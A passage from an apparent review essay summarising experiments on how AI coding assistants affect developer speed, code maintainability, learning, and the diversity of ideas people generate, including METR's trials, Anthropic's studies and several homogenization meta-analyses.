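Both of the newer intervals include zero. Better tools could plausibly explain the change from 19 percent longer to 18 percent shorter. But six of the original developers did not return, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part and which tasks they offered. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

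The figure for new developers doesn't quite fit the explanations of the first trial. If large, mature projects contributed to the slowdown, developers from smaller and newer projects should have gained more than the returning developers, but they seem to have gained less. The intervals are so wide that this difference could easily be chance. It could also come from the selection effect that led METR to distrust this whole trial, since developers who disliked working without AI stayed away or held back tasks.

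This biases the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts six of them to 90 minutes each and the other four to 30.

1. Done entirely with AI, the ten tasks take 660 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 34 percent.
2. She knows that any task she submits has an even chance of landing in the no-AI condition, and she dreads doing the four AI-friendly ones by hand. She keeps three of them out of the trial. The seven she submits would take 570 minutes with AI instead of 700, so the measured saving falls to about 19 percent.
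3. A second developer also has ten 100-minute tasks, and AI halves the time for every one. He refuses to do half his work by hand and never joins. Across both developers the true saving is 42 percent, but the trial still reports 19.

In the real trial, one developer avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would understate how long work takes without AI, making AI look worse by comparison.

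Task times had also become harder to measure. When a developer works on something else while an agent runs, it is not obvious how long the first task took. Counting all the waiting as work would hide much of the benefit of running tasks side by side. Some participants also said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce comparable work.

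METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, partly because of this selection and partly because of its conversations with participants. But developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, and the first trial had shown that such expectations can be badly wrong. The selection makes the estimates too low only if AI really does help more with those tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), uses METR's public data to estimate a speed gain of 6 percent over the whole sample. The estimate was 12 percent on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developers' predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger contrast, and gives no confidence intervals.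 The largest estimated gain for any one developer was 25 percent.

TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the upper end of those observed. This raised the overall gain to about 20 percent. TFD presents the figure as rough, exploratory and deliberately on the high side, and no calculation can recover data on tasks that nobody submitted. The case that METR's estimates are too low is fairly strong, but the size of the error is unknown. The gain could be much larger for the heaviest users of agents, who are the most likely to be missing from the data.

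### Maintainability and understanding

Engineers who finish sooner may leave code that is harder for the next developer to work on. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in a late 2024 experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, new participants each had to extend one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

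In the first phase, AI cut the median completion time by 30.7 percent. Habitual AI users gained more, with an average speed gain of 55.9 percent. Borg and colleagues call only the second phase a randomised trial, so the first-phase figures are weaker evidence than METR's that AI caused the difference. Habitual users may also differ from other developers in skill, not only in experience with AI. Still, the contrast with METR's result fits the explanations above, because these participants were adding one feature to a code base they hadn't spent years maintaining.

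The second phase gave no sign that saving time with AI made the code harder for the next developer to work on. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code extended it slightly faster than those who inherited handwritten code, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI-assisted code also scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, an automated rating from 1 to 10 that falls when a program finds known signs of hard-to-maintain code. That difference was significant only for solutions by habitual AI users.

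This is reassuring about one feature and one handover, but less so about a code base that grows for years under heavy AI use. Borg and colleagues recommend more research on code bloat and on developers who put less thought into what they build. None of their participants handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, a practice that has since become common.

Using an assistant may also have a downside for the person doing the work. Anthropic ran a trial with 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Only one group had an AI assistant, which could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Everyone knew that a quiz would follow, and nobody could use AI on it.

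The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group that coded by hand about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant could have done the task for them, but some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than roughly 77 percent of those who had coded by hand. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because finding errors is much of what an engineer still has to do once an assistant writes the code.

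Anthropic also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
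| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts were a little faster than the group without AI and scored almost as well. Those who delegated everything saved about five and a half minutes and scored far lower. Participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant but chose how to use it, so these results don't show that asking for explanations improves scores, though it may still be good advice. More capable or more curious engineers may ask better questions and would also do better on a quiz. The groups are also tiny, and the score of 86 percent comes from two people. Anthropic does not claim that the ways of working caused the scores.

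Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so it is unclear whether the gap would last. They were also learning something new, and someone who already knows Trio would give up less learning by letting the assistant write the code.

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, found a smaller loss of understanding and a much clearer gain in output. Their 69 participants in Italy, Spain and Switzerland were mostly computer science students, plus eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each participant did two coding tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they wanted and one without AI. One task was to build a small program from scratch, and the other was to extend an existing one, such as by adding a score to the game Snake. Participants could use web pages such as Stack Overflow in both conditions.

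Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task with AI, but they found no strong evidence of a difference in time. These results are compatible because participants who were still working at the 75-minute limit took the same time however much of the program they had finished, so for them working faster meant a more complete program. The tasks favoured the AI tools, because the researchers deliberately chose familiar kinds of program that language models handle well. They wanted to study what happens to understanding when AI does help.

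Martin-Lopez and colleagues had a language model write technical questions about each participant's own code as soon as the task was over. The median score was 87.5 percent after working with AI and 100 percent after working without it. Participants with AI had usually finished more of the program, so they may have faced questions about more code, which could explain some of the difference. Martin-Lopez and colleagues describe the result as a loss of "code ownership", a term they use only for the ability to answer questions about code one has just written.

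### Social scientists with a coding agent

The tasks in all of these trials took minutes or hours. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) covers six months of research work. Anthropic ran a baseline survey of quantitative social scientists in early 2026. In March it selected researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months, and compared them with a control group that did not get free access.

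After six months, the researchers with access had started 14 percent more empirical projects. They had not submitted or posted more papers.

The trial estimates the effect of being offered an agent rather than of using one. Researchers in the control group were free to use AI, and many did. Of the researchers offered an agent, 42 percent used AI for data analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The figures were 34 and 25 percent for cleaning data, and 39 and 28 percent for robustness checks, in which a researcher repeats an analysis under different assumptions to see if the result holds. So on each task, the offer changed whether perhaps one researcher in ten used AI at all. If only that tenth had benefited, they would have had to start more than twice as many projects as usual to raise the whole group's total by 14 percent. More likely, some researchers who would have used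 a chatbot anyway got more done with an agent, or chance inflated the figure.

The extra projects may still lead to publications, since six months is a short time to take a social science project from idea to finished paper. They may also pile up unfinished, because an agent that cleans data and runs analyses makes projects easier to start, but the researcher still has to interpret the results and write them up. In software, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, similarly find that gains in output are smaller than gains in coding.

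Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than those who had not, and a grader based on a language model rated their work higher. The agents may not explain these differences, because early adopters may already have been more productive. When Anthropic assigned access to the tool at random, it found no increase in papers within six months.

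### Limits of randomisation

In METR's first design, each developer worked both with and without AI. Differences between people largely cancelled out, so 16 participants were enough to detect an effect. Requiring everyone to work both ways became a weakness once people objected to doing half of their work without AI.

The alternatives have their own drawbacks. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason to stay away, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more of them to take part. If everyone is set the same task, no one can withhold tasks, but the task may not resemble real work, which was also the complaint about Peng and colleagues'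 web server. In May 2026, METR instead used a survey with separate questions about speed and value, although its own first trial is the best reason to be cautious with the answers.

No design can hide from participants whether they have AI. Some of METR's first group admitted to overusing it because they were in a study about it, and people who like the tools may work with more energy when they have them. None of these trials included a condition in which participants could ask a human colleague for help, so they don't show how an assistant compares with one.

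METR's most recent attempt, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of refusal by giving everyone AI. The pilot, from November, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All of them had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The result comes from a single task, and METR published it as an unpolished research note. It measures the gain from one model to the next, and the gain over working without AI could be larger or smaller.

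## Experiments on the range of options people consider

Saghi and colleagues recorded 20 programmers thinking aloud to look for evidence of how many options they considered, which finishing times don't show. All were students with three to twelve years of programming experience, and all but one were in master's or doctoral programmes. Each solved four Python problems, two with GitHub Copilot's chat (running GPT-4.1) and two with only a code editor.

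Half of the problems were algorithmic, with explicit limits on running time or memory. The others were small design tasks, such as a calendar application that handles scheduling conflicts. The researchers turned off Copilot's inline suggestions, so participants got help from it only when they asked. In pilot sessions, the inline suggestions had often supplied most of a solution before participants had time to think.

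| Solutions (40 in each condition) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 32 |
| Partially correct | 11 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 11 | 7 |
| Ran without errors | 19 | 35 |

A partially correct solution took a sound approach but mishandled an edge case or some secondary logic. Counting both correct and partially correct solutions, participants found a sound approach 29 times without AI and 33 times with it. So AI helped them more with turning sound ideas into correct programs than with finding sound ideas. They spent an average of 28 minutes on their two problems with AI and 35 minutes on the two without.

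With AI, participants spent less time thinking up ideas and did so less often. No other stage of the work changed significantly. Four participants pasted in the whole problem statement and let Copilot solve it, and three of those four had compared several algorithms when they worked alone. One of them said that having the assistant "made me lazy".

People can spend less time on ideas and still consider as many options, since reading three proposals takes less time than inventing one. Saghi and colleagues did not count the options each person considered, so their evidence on diversity comes from the finished solutions.

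### How alike the solutions were

The solutions contained about as many unique main ideas with AI as without it. The paper gives a total of 18 for each condition, although its breakdown by type of problem adds up to 20 without AI and 19 with it. There were 9 unique ideas without AI and 6 with it on algorithmic problems, and 11 without AI and 13 with it on design problems. None of these differences was statistically significant.

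The number of approaches people use doesn't show how evenly they are spread across them. Suppose twenty programmers use four approaches. If five choose each approach, two programmers picked at random will have chosen the same one about 21 percent of the time. If 17 choose one approach and the other three each choose a different one, two picked at random will match about 72 percent of the time.

To measure this, Saghi and colleagues used embeddings from a model built for code, which can also handle rough descriptions and unfinished programs. They calculated each solution's average distance from the other solutions to the same question in the same condition (with or without AI). They compared solutions only within questions because programs for different problems differ whether or not AI is used. To check whether chance could explain a difference between the conditions, they shuffled the condition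 labels within each question 1,000 times and repeated the calculation.

On algorithmic problems, the average distance was 44.9 percent smaller with AI, and shuffling the labels rarely produced a gap that large (p = 0.005). On design problems, the distance was 15 percent larger with AI, but this could easily be chance, and the direction of the difference varied across the four questions. Saghi and colleagues suggest that an algorithmic problem has only a few reasonable solutions and that the model keeps proposing the standard ones.

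The algorithmic result rests on very few programs. Participants got questions at random, and only two of the four questions had enough solutions both with and without AI to compare. The percentages in the paper imply that two people answered one of these questions with AI and six answered the other with AI. For the question with two people, the average distance between programs fell from 0.361 without AI to 0.231 with it, but the 0.231 comes from a single pair of programs. For the other question, the average fell from 0.223 to 0.112. The researchers found the same narrowing in several variations of their analysis, but all of them used the same few programs.

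Even if the effect is real, it may not matter much to the programmer. The comparison included only sound solutions, and a standard algorithm is often the right choice.

### Four ways of using the assistant

Saghi and colleagues also sorted the sessions with AI into four modes by who did the thinking. The names of the modes can be misleading, because in the "brainstormer" mode the AI comes up with the idea.

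| Mode | People | What the AI did | "Aha" moments | Unique ideas per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | 8 | Wrote code for the participant's idea | 49 | 0.72 |
| Verifier | 4 | Tested and debugged the participant's solution | At least 16 | Not given |
| Brainstormer | 3 | Proposed the idea and wrote the code | 4 | 0.42 |
| Copilot | 5 | Helped at every stage | 7 | 0.66 |

The researchers conclude that people who generated ideas themselves, as implementers and verifiers did, had more moments of insight and produced more diverse solutions. Implementers had about six insights each, while people in the brainstormer and copilot modes had fewer than two. The evidence on diversity is weaker, because the copilot group scored nearly as high as the implementers on unique ideas and only the brainstormers scored clearly lower.

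Participants also chose how to work, and some turned to the copilot mode because they were struggling. Saghi and colleagues therefore say that the advantage of thinking up one's own ideas is still a hypothesis to test.

The interviews suggest one way an assistant could narrow someone's thinking. Participants complained that the assistant returned a complete program even when they had asked only for ideas or pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Some found it easier to accept a nearly finished solution than to reshape it into what they had in mind.

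### Pooled estimates of homogenization

Two research teams have combined the experiments on collective diversity in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. In one, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 effects from 19 studies. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations towards more similar work. If similarity follows a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece resembles the rest of its group more than about 63 percent of unassisted pieces resemble theirs. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small and say that publication bias (the tendency of striking results to get published) does not explain it.

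Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger effect, a 0.86 standard deviation loss of diversity. On the same assumption, that corresponds to 81 percent instead of 63. But this estimate comes from only six observations in four studies, with 1,017 participants, and the confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

The six also differ from each other. Holzner and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.56. If their average is right, most experiments would fall between a loss of two standard deviations in diversity and a gain of a quarter of one. So even on this estimate, some uses of AI might not reduce diversity.

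One unusual result accounts for part of the gap between the two meta-analyses. When Holzner and colleagues leave it out, their estimate falls to 0.66, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.91. That is still higher than the other meta-analysis's estimate of 0.33, so other differences must contribute to the gap too.

The larger meta-analysis covers a wider mix of work. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it includes visual art and open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. It also compares essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Some of the later creators presumably worked without AI, which would weaken the measured effect. Holzner and colleagues' six observations all come from people writing stories, research proposals or business ideas. They searched for studies up to May 2025,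 while de Rooij and Biskjaer included work from early 2026.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest homogenization when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. This can explain only part of the difference, since half of the six observations in Holzner and colleagues' smaller meta-analysis involved story writing. But the finding matters for engineers, whose problems usually have many constraints. The effect in technical work could well be larger than 0.33, although none of those six observations involved code or engineering.

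Neither estimate means that individuals do worse work. Holzner and colleagues also found that people with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people without it. The gain was clearest for lay participants and was not detectable for academics or business professionals.

### When AI lengthens the list

The best evidence that AI can help people come up with more ideas comes from teams. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people listed an AI system's benefits, its risks and ways to reduce those risks. Some teams considered a chatbot companion, and others considered a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams could use an assistant running GPT-4.1 that gave hints, refined ideas and grouped the notes on a shared board.

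| Ideas listed | Chatbot, without AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, without AI | Kidney system, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Ways of reducing risks | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

Teams with AI listed 48 percent more ideas for the chatbot. Govers and colleagues report a 22 percent increase for the kidney system, but their own totals give 41 percent, and 22 percent matches only the increase in benefits. Teams with AI listed only 20 percent more risks for the chatbot and 10 percent more for the kidney system, so a team that mainly wants to know what could go wrong would gain less than the increase in total ideas suggests.

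These counts come from three teams per condition for the chatbot and two per condition for the kidney system, so one talkative group could change the result. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that share held for the chatbot teams, the AI supplied at most about 60 of their 242 ideas, too few to account for the increase of 79. The assistant may have prompted people to think of more ideas themselves, or those teams may have been more productive even without it.

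Outside raters judged the AI-assisted chatbot ideas better on six measures, including plausibility and ease of use, but Govers and colleagues found no overall gain in novelty or uniqueness. Quality was mostly about the same for the kidney system. The researchers also noticed that people tended to raise longer-term risks affecting whole systems, while the AI's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could or could not do.

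People can generate more ideas without considering a wider range of options. *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes an engineering experiment by Bordas and colleagues, who asked people to protect an egg dropped from ten metres. ChatGPT 3.5 helped the participants generate more ideas, but they stayed fixated on particular solutions.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people designed a chatbot avatar. According to Lin and colleagues, those who used an early image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used image search or worked unaided. Many copied keywords from the design brief into their prompts, so their images stayed close to the brief. Tools have changed since, but someone who pastes an error message into a chat and asks for a fix may limit the answers in a similar way.

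More recent design studies still find that ease can reduce thinking. In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026) had 35 students of user experience design produce 214 concepts, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT made the work faster and more convenient, but the students seemed less mentally engaged, much like the programmers who handed over the whole problem. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) had ten novice designers produce 96 office chair designs with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. They argue that the models themselves also get stuck on familiar solutions.

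### One person's range and a group's diversity

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic prompts for getting past creative blocks. Each ChatGPT user's own ideas were about as varied as those of someone using the cards, but the ideas of different ChatGPT users were more alike than those of different card users. ChatGPT users also produced more ideas, and more detailed ones.

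Suppose five engineers at the online shop each think about how to fix the slow order page before a meeting. Without an assistant, each thinks of two fixes, and the team has seven after removing duplicates. If they all ask the same assistant, and it gives each of them the same five fixes, every engineer has considered more options than before, but the team has two fewer to discuss.

An engineer working alone on the page benefits from the longer list of options if she can judge it well. She and her customers lose nothing if other shops choose the same fix. Similar answers are a problem for people who need different ones, such as a manager who asks five engineers for independent proposals or a company that wants a product unlike its competitors'. People who rely on the same answer can also end up making the same mistake.

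Scientific fields also depend on people having different ideas, since they make little progress if everyone pursues the same question. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a Claude Haiku model suggested one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers. Four of the 24 were in groups with repeated ideas. The pilot had no human comparison, and eight researchers in the same speciality might also have overlapped without AI.

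*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models were more likely than human researchers to propose linking separate literatures or combining existing methods, and that their ideas covered a much narrower range of types. The pattern held across model families and scientific fields. Such a suggestion may be useful to a researcher who has never thought of combining two methods, but if a whole field followed this advice, it could produce many combinations and too few other kinds of ideas.

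Human crowds still seem to have an advantage in novelty. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, summarises four experiments run by the researchers who wrote it. One collected circular-economy ideas, such as ways to reuse waste. A crowd working without AI scored higher on novelty than a single person working with AI, and produced most of the unusual proposals, including interlocking bricks made from foundry dust and waste plastic.

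The person with AI often scored higher on overall quality and on financial and environmental value. A company that needs a workable proposal quickly may therefore prefer one person with an assistant. If it can test many proposals and keep only the best, it has more to gain from the wider spread of the crowd's proposals, as in the best-of-n model.

### Remedies for narrow options

People can do their own thinking before consulting AI. A story-writing experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East compared several ways of dividing the work between people and AI. Stories were most alike when AI led and people only approved the result. They were somewhat more varied when people and AI worked together throughout. When people came up with the ideas and AI drafted the text, the stories were nearly as varied as those written without AI, and raters thought they were better and more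 interesting. This supports Saghi and colleagues' hypothesis about implementers, though in fiction rather than code.

An experiment with cartoon captions separated thinking up captions from choosing among them. Using AI to generate captions reduced their variety, while using it only to help choose preserved about as much variety as working without AI. However, caption quality improved most on average when people used AI for both steps.

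Many teams in Govers and colleagues' study wanted to exhaust their own ideas first and turned to the assistant when they got stuck or ran short of time. People had found an earlier version of the assistant intrusive because it offered ideas every few minutes. But waiting too long can also cause problems, and one participant said that under time pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said".

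In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who talked with an assistant that asked questions instead of giving answers had more diverse ideas than those who let a model produce ideas in one step. Their ideas were more varied after the conversation than before it. An assistant that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas when they listed unusual uses for an object, but not when they invented products. This result doesn't fit well with the finding by de Rooij and Biskjaer that homogenization is weaker in open-ended tasks. *Partnering with Generative AI* suggests that inventing a product made people look for a real need first, so they treated the suggestions as inspiration instead of simply adopting them.

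The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to repeat itself. In the circular-economy experiment, some users told the model after each answer to tackle a different problem and propose a different solution. The resulting ideas were about as novel as the crowd's and still better in overall quality. For the slow page, an engineer could ask for a fix that assumes a different cause from the previous ones, which should make the options less correlated.

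Personas are another way to vary the answers. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, AI plot ideas made people's stories more alike, but all of those plots came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025) revisited the experiment in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. They had GPT-4o write plots as ten invented characters with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking.

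| AI-written plots | Average similarity (100 = identical) |
|---|---|
| Same general prompt, no persona | 91.0 |
| Same persona | 87.4 |
| Different personas | 82.9 |

The small gap between the last two rows amounts to about 1.4 standard deviations because the scores are tightly bunched. People who then wrote stories with access to these plots produced work as diverse as that of people who had no AI. Stories by those who could see only one plot showed signs of even greater diversity. This remedy protects collective diversity even if each writer sees no more options than before, as long as different writers get different plots. An individual who wants a wider range would have to consult several personas.

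In *Focus Gen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested personas in visual design by giving simulated people life stories and preferences and having each one develop its own image. The images were more varied than those from a generic assistant, but the personas captured only part of the diversity of a comparable group of real people. Sixteen creative professionals who tried the system said it could suggest directions they had not expected but risked stereotyping the people it simulated.

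Some tools ask for options along named dimensions, such as colour, material and lighting. This makes the differences easy to see, but Choi and colleagues point out that the dimensions usually come from the designer's own prompts, so the search stays within what the designer already had in mind. In their experiments with both real and simulated people, a list of specific questions about preferences led to less varied images than one open question did. An engineer who asks for one fix to the query, one to the page and one to the server will get three kinds of fix, but may miss a kind she didn't name.

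Analogies may help people consider a wider range of options. The Inkspire tool suggests a physical image for an abstract quality, such as a tortoise for a car that should feel protective, then turns AI designs back into rough sketches. Designers made many more concept sketches with it than with a standard sketch-to-image tool, and rated it higher for inspiration and exploration. But Inkspire creates a new design after every pen stroke, so more designs do not necessarily mean more options in the sense used here. *Leveraging LLMs for Design Ideation* (2025) also tested an assistant that suggests analogies. Participants found it helpful, but the paper leaves the comparison of ideas produced with and without it for later work.

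Changing how a model works through a problem can also make its output more diverse. Wan and Kalman cite a study by Meincke and colleagues in which asking the model to reason step by step increased diversity the most of several prompting methods. They also cite work by Bordas and colleagues, who had the most success with introducing unrelated knowledge.

Asking five AI models the same question may provide far fewer than five independent opinions. Wenger and Kenett, whose work Dolan describes, gave 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity. Answers from different chatbots were much more alike than answers from different people. Raising the randomness of the models' output enough to change this produced nonsense.

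A more varied list can also be less useful. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* found that research directions have to fit the researcher as well as differ from everyone else's. Similarly, moving all of the shop's orders to a new kind of database would be a different way to speed up the page, but a poor one if nobody there knows how to run that database.

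## Studies of iterative refinement in work sessions, activity logs and one physics case

After the engineer at the online shop chooses a fix for the slow order page, she still has to make it work. In each round with an assistant, she requests a change, the assistant produces it, she checks the result, and she says what to correct.

The assistant saves time mainly on producing the change, but the engineer has to write the request, wait for the answer and read code she did not write. For example, if a change takes her 12 minutes to write and check by hand, and a round with the assistant takes 7 minutes (2 to write the request, 1 to wait and 4 to check the code), she saves 5 minutes when the first answer is right and loses 2 when she needs a second round. If every round has the same chance of success, she saves time on average only when that chance is above 7/12, or about 58 percent. This calculation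 extends the earlier cycle-time model by allowing a cycle to fail.

### Acceleration and exploration

The time a check takes depends on how much the user already knows. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, use an early version of GitHub Copilot. The distinction between acceleration (speeding up a known next step) and exploration (looking for an approach) comes from this study.

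Programmers who were accelerating had already split the task into small steps. They checked suggestions at a glance, looking for a function name or a loop they expected. Having to read long suggestions annoyed them because it broke their concentration. When exploring, programmers described what they wanted in a comment and often opened a pane with up to ten suggestions. They read the code line by line, checked the documentation and were more willing to accept flawed code and edit it. The participants spent a total of 249 minutes exploring and 105 accelerating.

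People explore options with an assistant when they most need help, which is also when they are least able to spot a mistake. One participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant never found the error and spent a long time adding unrelated code. Another trusted a method in an unfamiliar library because several suggestions used it. But suggestions from one model are correlated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

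Barke and colleagues had no comparison group without Copilot, so their study doesn't show how much time either way of working saves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on that study when designing the tasks for *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*. They asked programmers to label recordings of their own sessions instead of relying on observers. The 76 participants, mostly recruited from university courses, had 25 minutes for a task in Python or Java.

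People with AI ran code in a larger share of their labelled intervals than people without it, by about 10 percentage points, and read in a smaller share, by about 15. They also spent more of their intervals evaluating suggestions and rewriting prompts. Of the 62 people with AI, 32 finished every part of the task, but only 10 got every part right. None of the 14 people without AI finished. Wu and colleagues had put people who rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

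### Inline suggestions and chat at SAP

Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, studied 22 employees of the software company SAP. In each of two sessions, participants did six short tasks: coding, debugging, documenting code, writing tests, summarising and brainstorming. Half worked without Copilot in the first session, and everyone had it in the second. Participants with Copilot could choose inline suggestions, chat or both.

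| Copilot use, compared with none | Time | Chance of completing the task | Perceived workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions only | Shorter | No clear difference | Lower |
| Chat only | Shorter | Higher | Lower |
| Both | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Tasks done with only Copilot's inline suggestions or only its chat took a little over a third less time than tasks done without Copilot, after adjustments for task type, number of interactions and reported workload. Inline suggestions saved time in tasks with up to 13 interactions, and chat in tasks with up to six. Tasks with more interactions mostly took longer than the 343-second average without Copilot.

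A hard task or a bad first answer leads to more prompts, so long exchanges may result from trouble rather than cause it. It therefore doesn't follow that people should stop after six prompts. Using both tools may also be a result of trouble, since Brandebusemeyer and colleagues note that people mostly switched when the first tool had given unsatisfying results.

Task times did not differ significantly between the two groups or the two sessions, even though half of the participants had no Copilot in the first session. With so few people, this comparison could easily miss a real gain. But it depends less on the developers' choices than the savings in the table do, because those savings come from comparing tasks that developers chose to handle in different ways.

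Between the sessions, participants kept a diary of three ordinary working days. They used AI in 120 of 445 tasks and rated those tasks more mentally demanding and more productive. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, analyzed the same diaries by type of task. The developers used AI in 55 percent of development tasks but only about 8 percent of meetings and other activities, and they rated development more productive in general.

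Within development work, tasks done with AI scored 3.93 out of 6 for productivity and those done without it scored 3.72, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent productivity advantage may therefore have come from the kind of work people used AI for. Mental load was clearly higher with AI, at 4.72 out of 7 compared with 4.14 without it.

In the sessions, by contrast, using one form of Copilot was associated with a lower workload. The session tasks were short and self-contained, while everyday work involves more switching between code, tests and the assistant. Developers may also turn to AI when a task is already difficult.

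The participants said they turned to AI for feedback sooner than to their teammates. Before the study they tended to disagree that AI feedback was more helpful than their teammates' feedback, and during the working days they were undecided. An assistant that is easy to ask could therefore replace some conversations in which a colleague would have given better advice.

### Two years of editor logs

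In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 152 million events logged during ordinary work in JetBrains code editors between October 2022 and October 2024. They compared 400 devices whose users had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 devices that had never used it. The table shows the average change in each action's monthly count from one month to the next.

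| Action | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

For every 100-character increase in monthly typing, monthly deletions rose by about 17 among AI users and about 10 among non-users. The difference could reflect people trying and discarding more versions, or people removing bad suggestions. Deletion counts are also imprecise, since a single deletion can remove one letter or a whole block. The logs do not measure whether the code improved. A fall in debugging sessions, for instance, could mean fewer errors or less checking.

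The researchers' selection criteria probably exaggerate the difference in activity. A device in the AI group had to be active every month from April to October 2024. The others had to be active only in the first and last months of the study, and months without an action counted as zero. People who program more may also be more likely to adopt an assistant, and some "non-users" may have used ChatGPT in a browser. Sergeyuk and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the trends.

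They also surveyed 62 developers who used AI. Of these, 82 percent said it had made them more productive, but half had noticed no change in how often they edited their code, and 53 percent had noticed no change in how often they switched between tasks or trains of thought. JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) concludes that developers are largely unaware of the changes in their behaviour.

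The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the survey respondents were not the people in the logs, and 44 percent of them said they edited more. It is still plausible, because the trend for AI users amounts to about seven more returns to the editor per working day by the end of the two years, and anyone could miss a change that gradual.

### Three problems in quantum optics

*Solving tricky quantum optics problems with assistance from (artificial) intelligence* (Pandey, Hebbe Madhusudhana and colleagues, 2025) describes what the corrections can look like. The physicists gave three problems to publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

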